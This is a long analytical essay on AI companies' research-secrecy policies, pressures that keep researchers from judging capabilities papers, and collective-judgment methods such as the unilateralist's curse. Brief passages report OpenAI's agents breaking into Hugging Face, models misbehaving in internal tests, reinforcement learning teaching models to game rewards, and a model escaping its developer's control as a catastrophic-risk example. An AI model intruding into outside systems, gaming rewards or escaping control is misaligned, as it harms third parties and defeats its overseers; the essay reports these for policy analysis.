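Conjecture described its 2022 policy in enough detail for an outsider to trace how the company would handle a project under it. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

1. When a project starts, its leader and an appointed coordinator record what it covers, who knows about it and who should know. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive. They then classify the project as secret, private or public. Anything that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Any employee can ask for a project to start that way, and Leahy has to justify a refusal.
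2. Only people on a written list may know what a secret project is about. A private project is open to particular groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation. Staff may discuss a public project with anyone.
3. To let someone new into a secret project, a member asks the project leader and then tells everyone on the list. The coordinator settles objections and has a final veto.
4. To make a secret project private, all its members and the coordinator have to agree. To make a private project public, all its members have to agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for that role.
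5. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, senior leaders included. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes.

Conjecture wanted the lists to be short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people independently has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Conjecture also applied the policy to techniques that other people had already published. It considered it dangerous to reveal that it had used a published method for training networks faster, or was even interested in doing so, because this would attract attention to the method. An employee who warned in public that some obscure paper would speed up training would come close to breaking that rule. This in effect made avoiding attention hazards a condition of employment. But Conjecture did not ask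 staff to keep quiet about methods that don't work, so they could still have revealed by elimination which ones do.

Conjecture wanted its staff to be open about the secrecy. If an outsider asked directly, staff were supposed to say that they were following a policy of keeping some things secret and explain why, so the outsider would at least know that the silence was deliberate.

### Anthropic's three categories

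In *Core views*, published in 2023, Anthropic divided its research into three categories:

- *Capabilities* research includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement-learning algorithms. Anthropic generally doesn't publish this work, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.
- *Alignment capabilities* research develops training methods that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF belongs here, and so does Constitutional AI, which uses a model's own feedback, guided by written principles, in place of much of the human feedback.
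- *Alignment science* tests whether systems are really aligned and how well those training methods work. It includes interpretability.

Under this scheme Anthropic would have kept a design like Hyena to itself, while publishing the interpretability research that helped an outside group invent it. The scheme sorts research by its purpose, which doesn't always match its effects. Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment methods are often economically valuable, but insisted that RLHF "really" was safety research, partly because later safety methods had built on it. It also suggested that if alignment work makes models more valuable, developers may invest more in safety. Nielsen had argued that RLHF speeds up dangerous AI through this same commercial value, so a company that agreed with him would have withheld RLHF.

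*Core views* doesn't mention the case-by-case review that Olah described on LessWrong. Outsiders know the principle but can't see how Anthropic applies it. Publishing a list of withheld results would partly defeat the purpose of withholding them.

Anthropic was also cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then a release would reveal less to competitors, though waiting longer would also have carried more commercial risk.

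### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

Some people in the safety community believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than any its rivals had made public. They accused it of breaking this promise in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 and reported that the model beat GPT-4 on many tests. Several relied on their memories of conversations with the company's leaders or staff. Others replied that Anthropic had made no such commitment in public.

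*Core views* could leave readers with different impressions of whether Anthropic intended to lead the field. Anthropic wrote that it must make "every effort" to avoid a situation in which research motivated by safety speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and its account of holding Claude back suggests that it intended to stay behind other developers. But it also argued that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems. It believed that its most serious safety concerns might arise only with near-human systems, and that some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only on large models. It said it was planning two public commitments, neither of which would prevent it from leading the field: to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation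 evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

*Core views* contains no promise to stay behind the capabilities frontier. If Anthropic's leaders made one in private, outsiders can't confirm its wording or whether it had conditions.

Anthropic still has *Core views* on its website, and a link beneath it now describes Claude Opus 5 as a "step change improvement" for its tier. That description does not suggest reluctance to demonstrate new capabilities, but it is compatible with the publication policy because a company can sell a model without explaining how it made it. Competitors still learn from the product that something is possible, which Bostrom called an idea hazard. People outside the company have no paper to read about the research behind the model, so customers can judge only the model itself.

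### Delays for competitive reasons

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's "Tech companies go dark about AI advances" reported in February 2024 that, because of ChatGPT, the top AI companies were now asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing research. OpenAI had already left the size, design and training methods of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety.

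In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was delaying "strategic" papers by up to six months for competitive reasons. The methods rivals would most like to read about, those that make models better or cheaper, are also the ones a worried safety researcher would most like to delay. The policy may therefore slow the spread of capabilities research without anyone at the company having to decide that a paper is dangerous.

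It is unclear how much the six-month delay slows overall progress, since DeepMind can use the method in the meantime and rivals may discover it independently. The delay also keeps the method from outside safety researchers, who might have used the time to look for problems. Anyone who publishes a verdict when the paper comes out may be judging a method that is already part of a product.

### How much AI start-ups publish

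In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies scientific research, and his colleagues posted a preprint on how much AI start-ups contribute to the scientific literature. Xu (许, 2026) described the method and results in the *China Science Daily* article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper").

The researchers studied all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted the journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints that had a company researcher as first or corresponding author, which they took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially. They found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

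More than half of the companies had no papers that met the criteria, so the others must have averaged at least 13 each. The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria. In 2025 the unicorns accounted for about one in a thousand of all AI papers.

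These figures don't measure how many results companies withhold. A company that sells an application built on someone else's model may have no research to publish. The authorship rule excludes papers on which company staff assisted a university team, and it credits a paper by a hundred OpenAI employees to only one or two of them. The researchers also didn't track blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals.

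The sample also excludes the largest corporate publishers, because they aren't start-ups. *Who is leading in AI? (2023)* reports that Google and Microsoft had led the industry in publications and citations over the previous 13 years. Without data on Google, the Stanford figures can't show whether DeepMind's delays reduced its output.

The last of the Stanford figures shows why a random sample of AI papers, checked for public comments, would be a poor guide to how often alignment researchers give verdicts. A sample of 1,000 papers from 2025 would contain about one led by a unicorn, although unicorns such as OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies whose research worries people most. Even a perfect count would mostly measure what researchers think of work from universities and large technology companies.

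### Telling safety from commerce

The policies differ in what they restrict and in who makes the decision.

| | What it withholds | Who decides | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | not specified | not specified | safety and security |
| MIRI, 2018 | most results | the institute, by explicit decision to release | possible capabilities gains, speed, freedom to think |
| Conjecture, 2022 | anything that might bring AGI closer | project members and a coordinator, then trusted outsiders | acceleration of AGI |
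| Anthropic, 2023 | most capabilities research | the company, with formal review of difficult cases | acceleration of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "strategic" papers, for up to six months | the company | competition, according to the *Financial Times* |

None of the four organisations that published a policy committed to explaining individual decisions publicly. Outsiders have to guess why a particular result never appeared, and in capabilities research the two main motives, profit and safety, are usually both reasons for secrecy. For example, a cheaper way to train models is worth money and also speeds up AI, so a company would keep it secret whether it cared only about profit or only about safety.

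A company worried mainly about safety might share a sensitive result with a careful rival, while one worried mainly about profit would have little reason to. MIRI kept open the option of passing findings to other closed safety groups, and Conjecture's private level allowed the same. The safety-minded company should also publish research that makes its own products look bad, and its safety publications should increase as its capabilities publications decline, as OpenAI expected in 2018. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a study that found the industry withholding key information, which suggests that safety publications have at best partly replaced capabilities publications. These tests are hard to apply from outside, because companies don't announce the secrets they share with rivals and the public seldom hears about embarrassing papers that a company decided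 not to release.

Publication rules explain less of the silence about other people's papers, because nearly all the rules concern an organisation's own results. Anthropic's three categories do not prevent an employee from saying that a university group's new architecture is bad for the world. Conjecture's rule on published techniques comes closest to forbidding such remarks, but Conjecture is a small company. If employees of the larger laboratories avoid making them, they are following an unwritten rule or have reasons of their own.

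The rules better explain why there may be no paper to discuss. Companies have stronger commercial and safety reasons to withhold more important advances, so the papers outsiders can read probably omit many of the results most worth judging. Employees may privately fear unreleased models, but other researchers see only the finished product and perhaps a report that omits the methods. This may partly explain why people in these debates judge companies and products much more freely than papers.

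## Careers, funding and professional relations

Company publication rules mostly leave employees free to comment on other people's papers, so employees who keep quiet may have personal reasons. A researcher who gives a verdict could lose a job, shares, access to unreleased models, a grant or a future collaborator. It is easy to show that researchers have these interests, but harder to show that the interests stop them from criticising AI companies, and harder still to show that they stop them from judging papers.

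The table grades the evidence for each step. "Documented" means a contract, a law or undisputed facts establish the step, "reported" means people describe it from their own experience, and "inferred" means someone deduces it from the circumstances.

| Incentive | It exists | It limits criticism of companies | It limits verdicts on papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and equity | documented | reported | inferred |
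| Contract terms | documented | reported | inferred, mainly for the company's own papers |
| Access to models and staff | documented | reported | inferred |
| Shared funders | partly documented | inferred | inferred |
| Good relations with other researchers | reported | reported | reported by one person, about criticising individuals |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement. Willison quotes her as writing that it forbade them to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives" or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned), likely worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.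 *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. It quotes the central clause, which banned disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could apparently have called a university group's new architecture dangerous without breaking this clause. Saying that an OpenAI paper had made a catastrophe more likely would have been riskier, although one person who signed later got legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for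 approval.

Later that month OpenAI said it would drop the clause from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). At first only five people said publicly that OpenAI had released them. A possible reason, according to one former employee, is that OpenAI's email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so this person asked for permission before saying anything.

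Piper was nevertheless "quite confident" that the release was real and widespread. About half a dozen former employees already in touch with Piper all later said that OpenAI had released them, and Piper saw nothing they had in common that would have let OpenAI single them out. The exceptions were agreements that bound both sides. Piper said these included the agreement with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably those with the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI.

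The post listed Christiano among the former OpenAI employees who might have signed the agreement, but nobody in the discussion established whether he had. If he did, it did not stop him: more than a year before OpenAI released anyone from the agreement, he publicly estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to consider their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). Like most of the other public criticism, theirs was about the company's structure and conduct.

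### What former employees say held them back

Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, evidently wrote the most detailed first-hand account, a comment under the LessWrong post. Barnes had signed OpenAI's agreement but had assumed it allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and did not recall worrying about financial penalties. Signing probably had some effect, because Barnes wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that companies would share confidential information.

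Even so, Barnes and many other researchers had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. Barnes thought three other pressures mattered most:

- Confidentiality agreements cover anything a person learned inside a company, whether or not it is disparaging.
- Companies have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate, enforce confidentiality more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.
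- Many people want to be researchers or neutral experts, and don't want others to see them as campaigners.

Confidentiality can prevent people from explaining their opinion of a published paper, though not from giving it. An employee may know that a technique in an obscure paper works very well on an unreleased model. The employee can't reveal this, even though it would make their verdict much better than an outsider's.

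In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. People bound by such agreements could hardly give more, but without more detail, readers could not judge how serious the concerns were.

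Employment can also change what people believe. In an online argument about pausing AI development, an OpenAI researcher added a note about his employer at a commenter's suggestion. The commenter recalled becoming "much more positive about ads" after joining Google, then slowly growing cynical again after leaving. If AI companies affect their staff in the same way, some employees may sincerely think their employer's research is harmless. They would not feel silenced, so asking them about their motives would not reveal the effect.

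### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report dangers. According to the text published by FindLaw, the law protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee must tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

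SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that nobody yet knows how many people that includes. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, and it doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

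SB 53's whistleblower protections cover hardly any judgments about papers and are better suited to dangers that only insiders can see. Suppose an employee of a large AI company writes on LessWrong that a newly published training method is bad for the world. The employee is addressing the public, which is not on the law's list of protected recipients. If a university developed the method, the complaint also isn't about the employer's activities. If the employer developed it, the employee could take the concern to the attorney general, but would need to connect a general speed-up of AI to a specific and substantial danger.

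### Dismissals and access to models

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported Korbak's account that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR and that it put nothing in writing. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting and failed to remove.

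OpenAI said the three employees it fired had each broken its rules on sensitive information more than once. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three disputed this and said their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates for whistleblowers accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of Congress had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

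The dismissals are documented, but the reason for them is disputed. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. No published account mentions a judgment about a paper. Employees might still infer from these accounts that any safety-related remark to outsiders carries some risk.

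Outside evaluators depend on companies for access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days of access to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and nothing obliges a company to invite its critics back. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have feared losing access, but it may also have had confidentiality obligations or not wanted to discuss another organisation's staff. Despite its dependence on OpenAI, METR had published findings about how badly the company's agents behaved.

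### Shared funders

The evidence about funders is the thinnest. One effective altruist complained online about a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The report treated continued progress in AI capabilities as important and did not mention alignment, although Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety, had given more than $50 million to set up the think tank. A researcher who hopes for a grant from such a funder might hesitate to criticize work it supports.

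Company shares are another source of money for safety research. Barnes pledged in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and another commenter suggested that former employees might avoid risking their equity because they want to fund safety work with it. If so, even an unselfish person has a reason not to upset the company. But nobody in these discussions reported withholding a judgment to protect a grant or a donation.

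### Whether to shun capabilities researchers

Some effective altruists have asked why their community is so friendly to people who do capabilities research. One of them wrote that the community seemed to agree such work was "really bad", yet its events were full of people who did it or sold AI products. The writer thought charitable social norms made it impossible even to start a conversation about this. They compared the situation to having to hide one's fear when meeting gain-of-function researchers at parties, who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

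One writer wanted capabilities researchers to lose status in the community and thought ostracizing them was justified. Social pressure had worked on the writer, who became vegan partly because the people they most admired were vegan. On this view, the small number of effective altruists doesn't matter as long as some capabilities researchers want their respect.

The main objection to cutting off capabilities researchers was that the safety community is much smaller than theirs. They would carry on without it and become less willing to listen to arguments about alignment or to change fields. A commenter doubted that leading machine-learning researchers wanted effective altruists' approval most. Others argued that safety-minded people at OpenAI and DeepMind had set up safety teams there, and that less careful people would take their jobs if they left. Capabilities work was also one of the best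 ways to learn the skills that alignment research needs, though one writer suspected that many who planned to switch to safety later never would.

In a debate about whether a careers organisation should advertise jobs at AI companies, one person argued that capabilities researchers would probably take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with somebody who was worried about it.

Several people preferred something between charity and ostracism. One resolved to stay cordial with capabilities researchers while telling them that their work was very harmful. Another ran a cryptocurrency venture group whose members had promised to give away everything they made above $2 million after tax. This person suggested that people who do capabilities work for the sake of safety should make similarly specific commitments before anyone trusts their motives.

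Neither side had evidence of what shunning would do. The objection about numbers is persuasive against cutting people off, but much weaker against judging their papers, because researchers often criticise each other's work and stay on speaking terms. Still, being told that one's paper has made human extinction more likely is harder to take than a complaint about its statistics.

The commenter who had complained about the think tank's report said they felt independent enough to criticise large organisations publicly, but were less comfortable criticising individual researchers and preferred to persuade them to move towards alignment. This is first-hand evidence of a preference that would produce the observed pattern of blunt public attacks on companies and private conversations with the people who write papers, though it comes from only one person.

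Four years after the original discussion, someone asked a defender of charitable norms for an update. The defender now thought the writer had been "significantly closer to the correct position". But the defender also thought both of them should first have asked what alignment research and capabilities research were, and whether anyone could tell them apart clearly enough to decide whom to ostracise.

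### What employees say anonymously

The best recent evidence of a gap between private and public judgement is a November 2026 Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

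OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The sources were not a representative sample, so their number is weak evidence of how common these fears are. The general alarm was already public, since Anthropic's alignment lead had written under his own name in September that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The anonymous sources added details about how the models behaved in internal tests and how far employees trusted their executives. Confidentiality agreements would account for much of the difference between the anonymous and public statements, since the models were unreleased.

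At least some employees in the report had reached very firm opinions, which also bears on the idea that researchers stay silent because they have none. But they could see these models misbehave in tests, and nobody can directly observe a paper's effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Mills's sources worried about models and broad techniques, including reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to game its rewards. Mills mentions no research paper that they considered harmful, but was reporting on models and may not have asked about papers.

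### Testing the explanation

Safety researchers often criticise AI companies prominently, which embarrasses an employer far more than an obscure remark about a paper would. If fear for their careers kept them quiet about capabilities papers, they should be even more careful about this kind of criticism. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described safety researchers publicly leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

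Some AI researchers are outspoken partly because the best researchers are scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after, and loose rules that let researchers "trash rivals" on social media. People with that much bargaining power can risk annoying their employers. A junior researcher, or one waiting for a work visa, may not be able to, so the outspokenness of a few top researchers doesn't show that everyone feels free to speak.

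Collaboration doesn't always prevent criticism. On 28 September 2026 Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, published a paper whose co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan told journalists the next day that AI companies could not be fully trusted to report on the safety of their own models.

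An even bigger difficulty for the career explanation is that some people with little to lose also avoid these judgments. Soares criticised capabilities work at four named companies and Leake criticised RLHF, but neither singled out an obscure paper, and neither seemed anxious to please an AI company. LessWrong commenters, many of whom write under pseudonyms, were just as reluctant to say whether the H3 and Hyena papers should have been published. These are examples rather than a count, but the career explanation predicts that such people would be the bluntest.

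Alignment researchers also seem to rarely praise capabilities papers as good for safety, except when defending their own work or their company's. They have a career incentive to give such praise, because it would please the papers' authors and carry no risk with an employer, but it might also damage their standing among colleagues who worry about acceleration.

Incentives best explain why insiders say little about their own company's unpublished research, and why some critics prefer to approach an author privately. They don't explain why an independent researcher who has already called a whole company reckless would hesitate to judge a paper by strangers.

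One of Christiano's ideas could help to separate fear from other causes of researchers' silence. He proposed that companies mark certain public statements and let employees anonymously attach objections for everyone to read. Barnes liked the idea for promises about when a company would stop development, and a company could also use it for its research papers. If employees then attached verdicts they had never given under their own names, fear of the consequences would be a likely reason for their earlier silence. If they attached none, the difficulty of judging a paper would seem the more important cause, though they might still distrust the promise of anonymity.

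## Attempts to judge research collectively

Anonymous objections would reveal what individual employees think, but employees who speak freely can still be wrong about a paper. Since 2020, researchers have tried to pool or check judgements about research using methods that include surveys, forms for authors, statistical tests and expert comparisons. If experts disagree even when they have time, privacy and a clear question, then they stay silent in public more because the judgement is difficult than because they are afraid.

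### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten well-meaning groups independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do harm. Each group has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 89%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though no group is selfish or unusually careless.

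Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the problem its name and a simple model. An action has a true value *V*, negative if the action does harm. Each of *N* people sees *V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the total is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that the error is below *x*, one person takes a harmful action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

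One of the remedies they discuss is a majority vote. With *p* at 20%, it makes a large difference:

| Groups able to publish | At least one wrongly favours publishing | More than half wrongly favour publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that the groups make independent errors. If all ten rely on the same argument, they are wrong together 20% of the time, and voting doesn't help.

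Voting also requires people to know who else has made the discovery and to talk about it, and they may disagree about whether a hazardous idea should be discussed at all. A group that can't consult anyone can still correct for the curse by asking how good publication would be if every other group had looked at the same discovery and decided not to publish. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four, 1.

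Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone facing the unilateralist's curse to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel it. People can do this by sharing what they know, adjusting their own estimates or letting the group decide, and the best method depends on the situation. People who let the group decide can still disagree with it, and so "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, they agreed on guidelines for resuming.

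The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good. Conjecture, the alignment company, required every member of a secret project to agree before sharing it more widely. If ten members each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, the result would stay secret 89% of the time.

One person can also act for everyone by publicly warning about an obscure paper, because the warning may create an attention hazard that nobody can undo. A researcher worried about such a paper therefore has a reason to ask colleagues first, which would lead to the private documents that Hobbhahn and Chan described. The case for public verdicts is stronger when everyone has already read the paper, because one mistaken verdict does little damage if other people can reply to it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that as a group grows, the highest of its estimates gets less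 accurate while the average gets more accurate. If many people published verdicts on a famous paper, readers could use the average.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical evidence for their advice is poor. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries would have voted against them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against Bostrom and colleagues. Their own answer to the historical evidence is that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because earlier scholars were far too deferential. Science now rewards originality, so acting alone may no longer be needed to offset that deference. This is plausible, but they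 offer no count of good and bad unilateral acts, and neither point shows whether alignment researchers today defer too much or too little.

### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language models, and systems built from them, could do in the real world. She expected the measurements to bring superhuman AI closer, because they might reveal commercial uses to investors or help developers refine their designs. But, like Christiano, she thought the benefits of sharing such information were larger. Before going ahead, she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing catastrophic risk from AI whether the funding would be net positive. She mainly wanted to check whether she was about to fall for the unilateralist's curse.

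Thirty people replied to Cotra. When she asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Their considered views were much more favourable: 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Only 17 let her say that they had taken part, and eight of those let her share any of their answers. Subtracting those eight people's answers from the totals gives the combined answers of the other 22.

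| Considered view | All 30 | The eight who shared answers | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Leaning positive | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| No idea | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaning negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About 88% of those who shared their answers were positive, against 82% of the others. The numbers are small, but there is no sign of widespread private hostility, though the one person who leaned negative kept that answer private. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a narrow majority.

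The answers are a less reliable measure of how sure people were. Cotra asked respondents to choose "positive" if they were as confident as they ever get about disputed questions of AI strategy. Someone who is never more than 55% confident on such questions could therefore have chosen it at 55%.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over grants in the field, had chosen the 47 people herself, and had opened her email by announcing what she wanted to launch. Respondents knew she would see their names. She did disclose that she was married to Christiano, who ran ARC Evals' parent organisation, and she barred ARC Evals from applying. But respondents who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to oppose her, so their private answers may not be exactly what they thought.

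In the published comments, Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but only if the money went to modest projects. He would have objected to a $5 million run that trained advanced models on many game environments, but thought fine-tuning for under $1 million was probably good. Soares rated his view as fully independent and still answered "no idea". He feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what people would do once they discovered dangerous capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the funding was good, and was as confident of this as he ever was about AI strategy, though he gave even odds that Cotra had something better to do.

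The survey is evidence against the idea that such effects are too hard to judge. Of the 30 people, 26 said whether the effect would be good or bad, and 25 said they had mostly formed their own view. But it doesn't show that they have similar opinions about papers and keep them private. Cotra described a specific plan, supplied a page of arguments on each side, and could still cancel the plan. Judging a published paper can't stop its publication, so researchers have less reason to do it. Most respondents also approved of a colleague's plan, which is easier than telling a stranger that their work did harm.

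### What authors wrote about their own papers

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran a much larger experiment, requiring authors to include a statement of their paper's broader impact on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

Most authors wrote a short paragraph. The average was 169 words, and about 10% effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The organisers had allowed this for very theoretical work, and a quarter of theory papers did it, compared with 2% of applications papers. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

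Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". These counts are crude because an author who denies any negative effect still uses the word "negative". But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements closely and found the same tendency. Some authors listed only benefits. Others said the consequences depended on how people used the method and were therefore hard to discuss, which is close to what alignment researchers say about capabilities papers.

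The organisers had given confusing instructions. They wrote in the call for papers that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds, but promised elsewhere not to reject one solely because of its impact statement. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, respondents were nonchalant about the statements and considered them a burden. Most had spent less than two hours on theirs.

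In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, and the checklist gave them some of both. It was also less informative, because an author can tick a box without judging how large an effect is or whether it outweighs the benefits.

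This doesn't show that authors can't assess their own work. Ashurst and colleagues found some thoughtful statements, and the organisers ended the original scheme after one year. The incentives were bad, though, because authors gained nothing by describing a serious harm and might have attracted an ethics review. The most common topics, such as privacy, fairness and robustness, were also well established, and none of them concerned whether a paper brings dangerous AI closer.

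*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes a risk sheet for authors to complete about their own work. In one part, authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and describe a way in which it "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks" (existential risks). They then answer yes-or-no questions, including whether the work helps research towards any of a long list of goals, such as efficiency, scalability, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions.

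Hyena, the efficient architecture from 2023, would get a yes on the sheet because the list includes efficiency and scalability. RLHF, which Anthropic counts as safety research, would also get a yes because the list includes helpfulness and following instructions. The sheet is useful for exposing this kind of overlap between safety and capabilities research. But the list covers so much of machine learning that a yes reveals little about the size of an advance. A 1% gain in efficiency gets the same answer as a tenfold one. The sheet also assumes that the work helps safety on balance, so it suits researchers who already claim that, and those writing an ordinary capabilities paper have little reason to fill it in.

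### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Narrower questions are sometimes easier to answer. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered when publishing a result does more to help people misuse it than to help others stop them.

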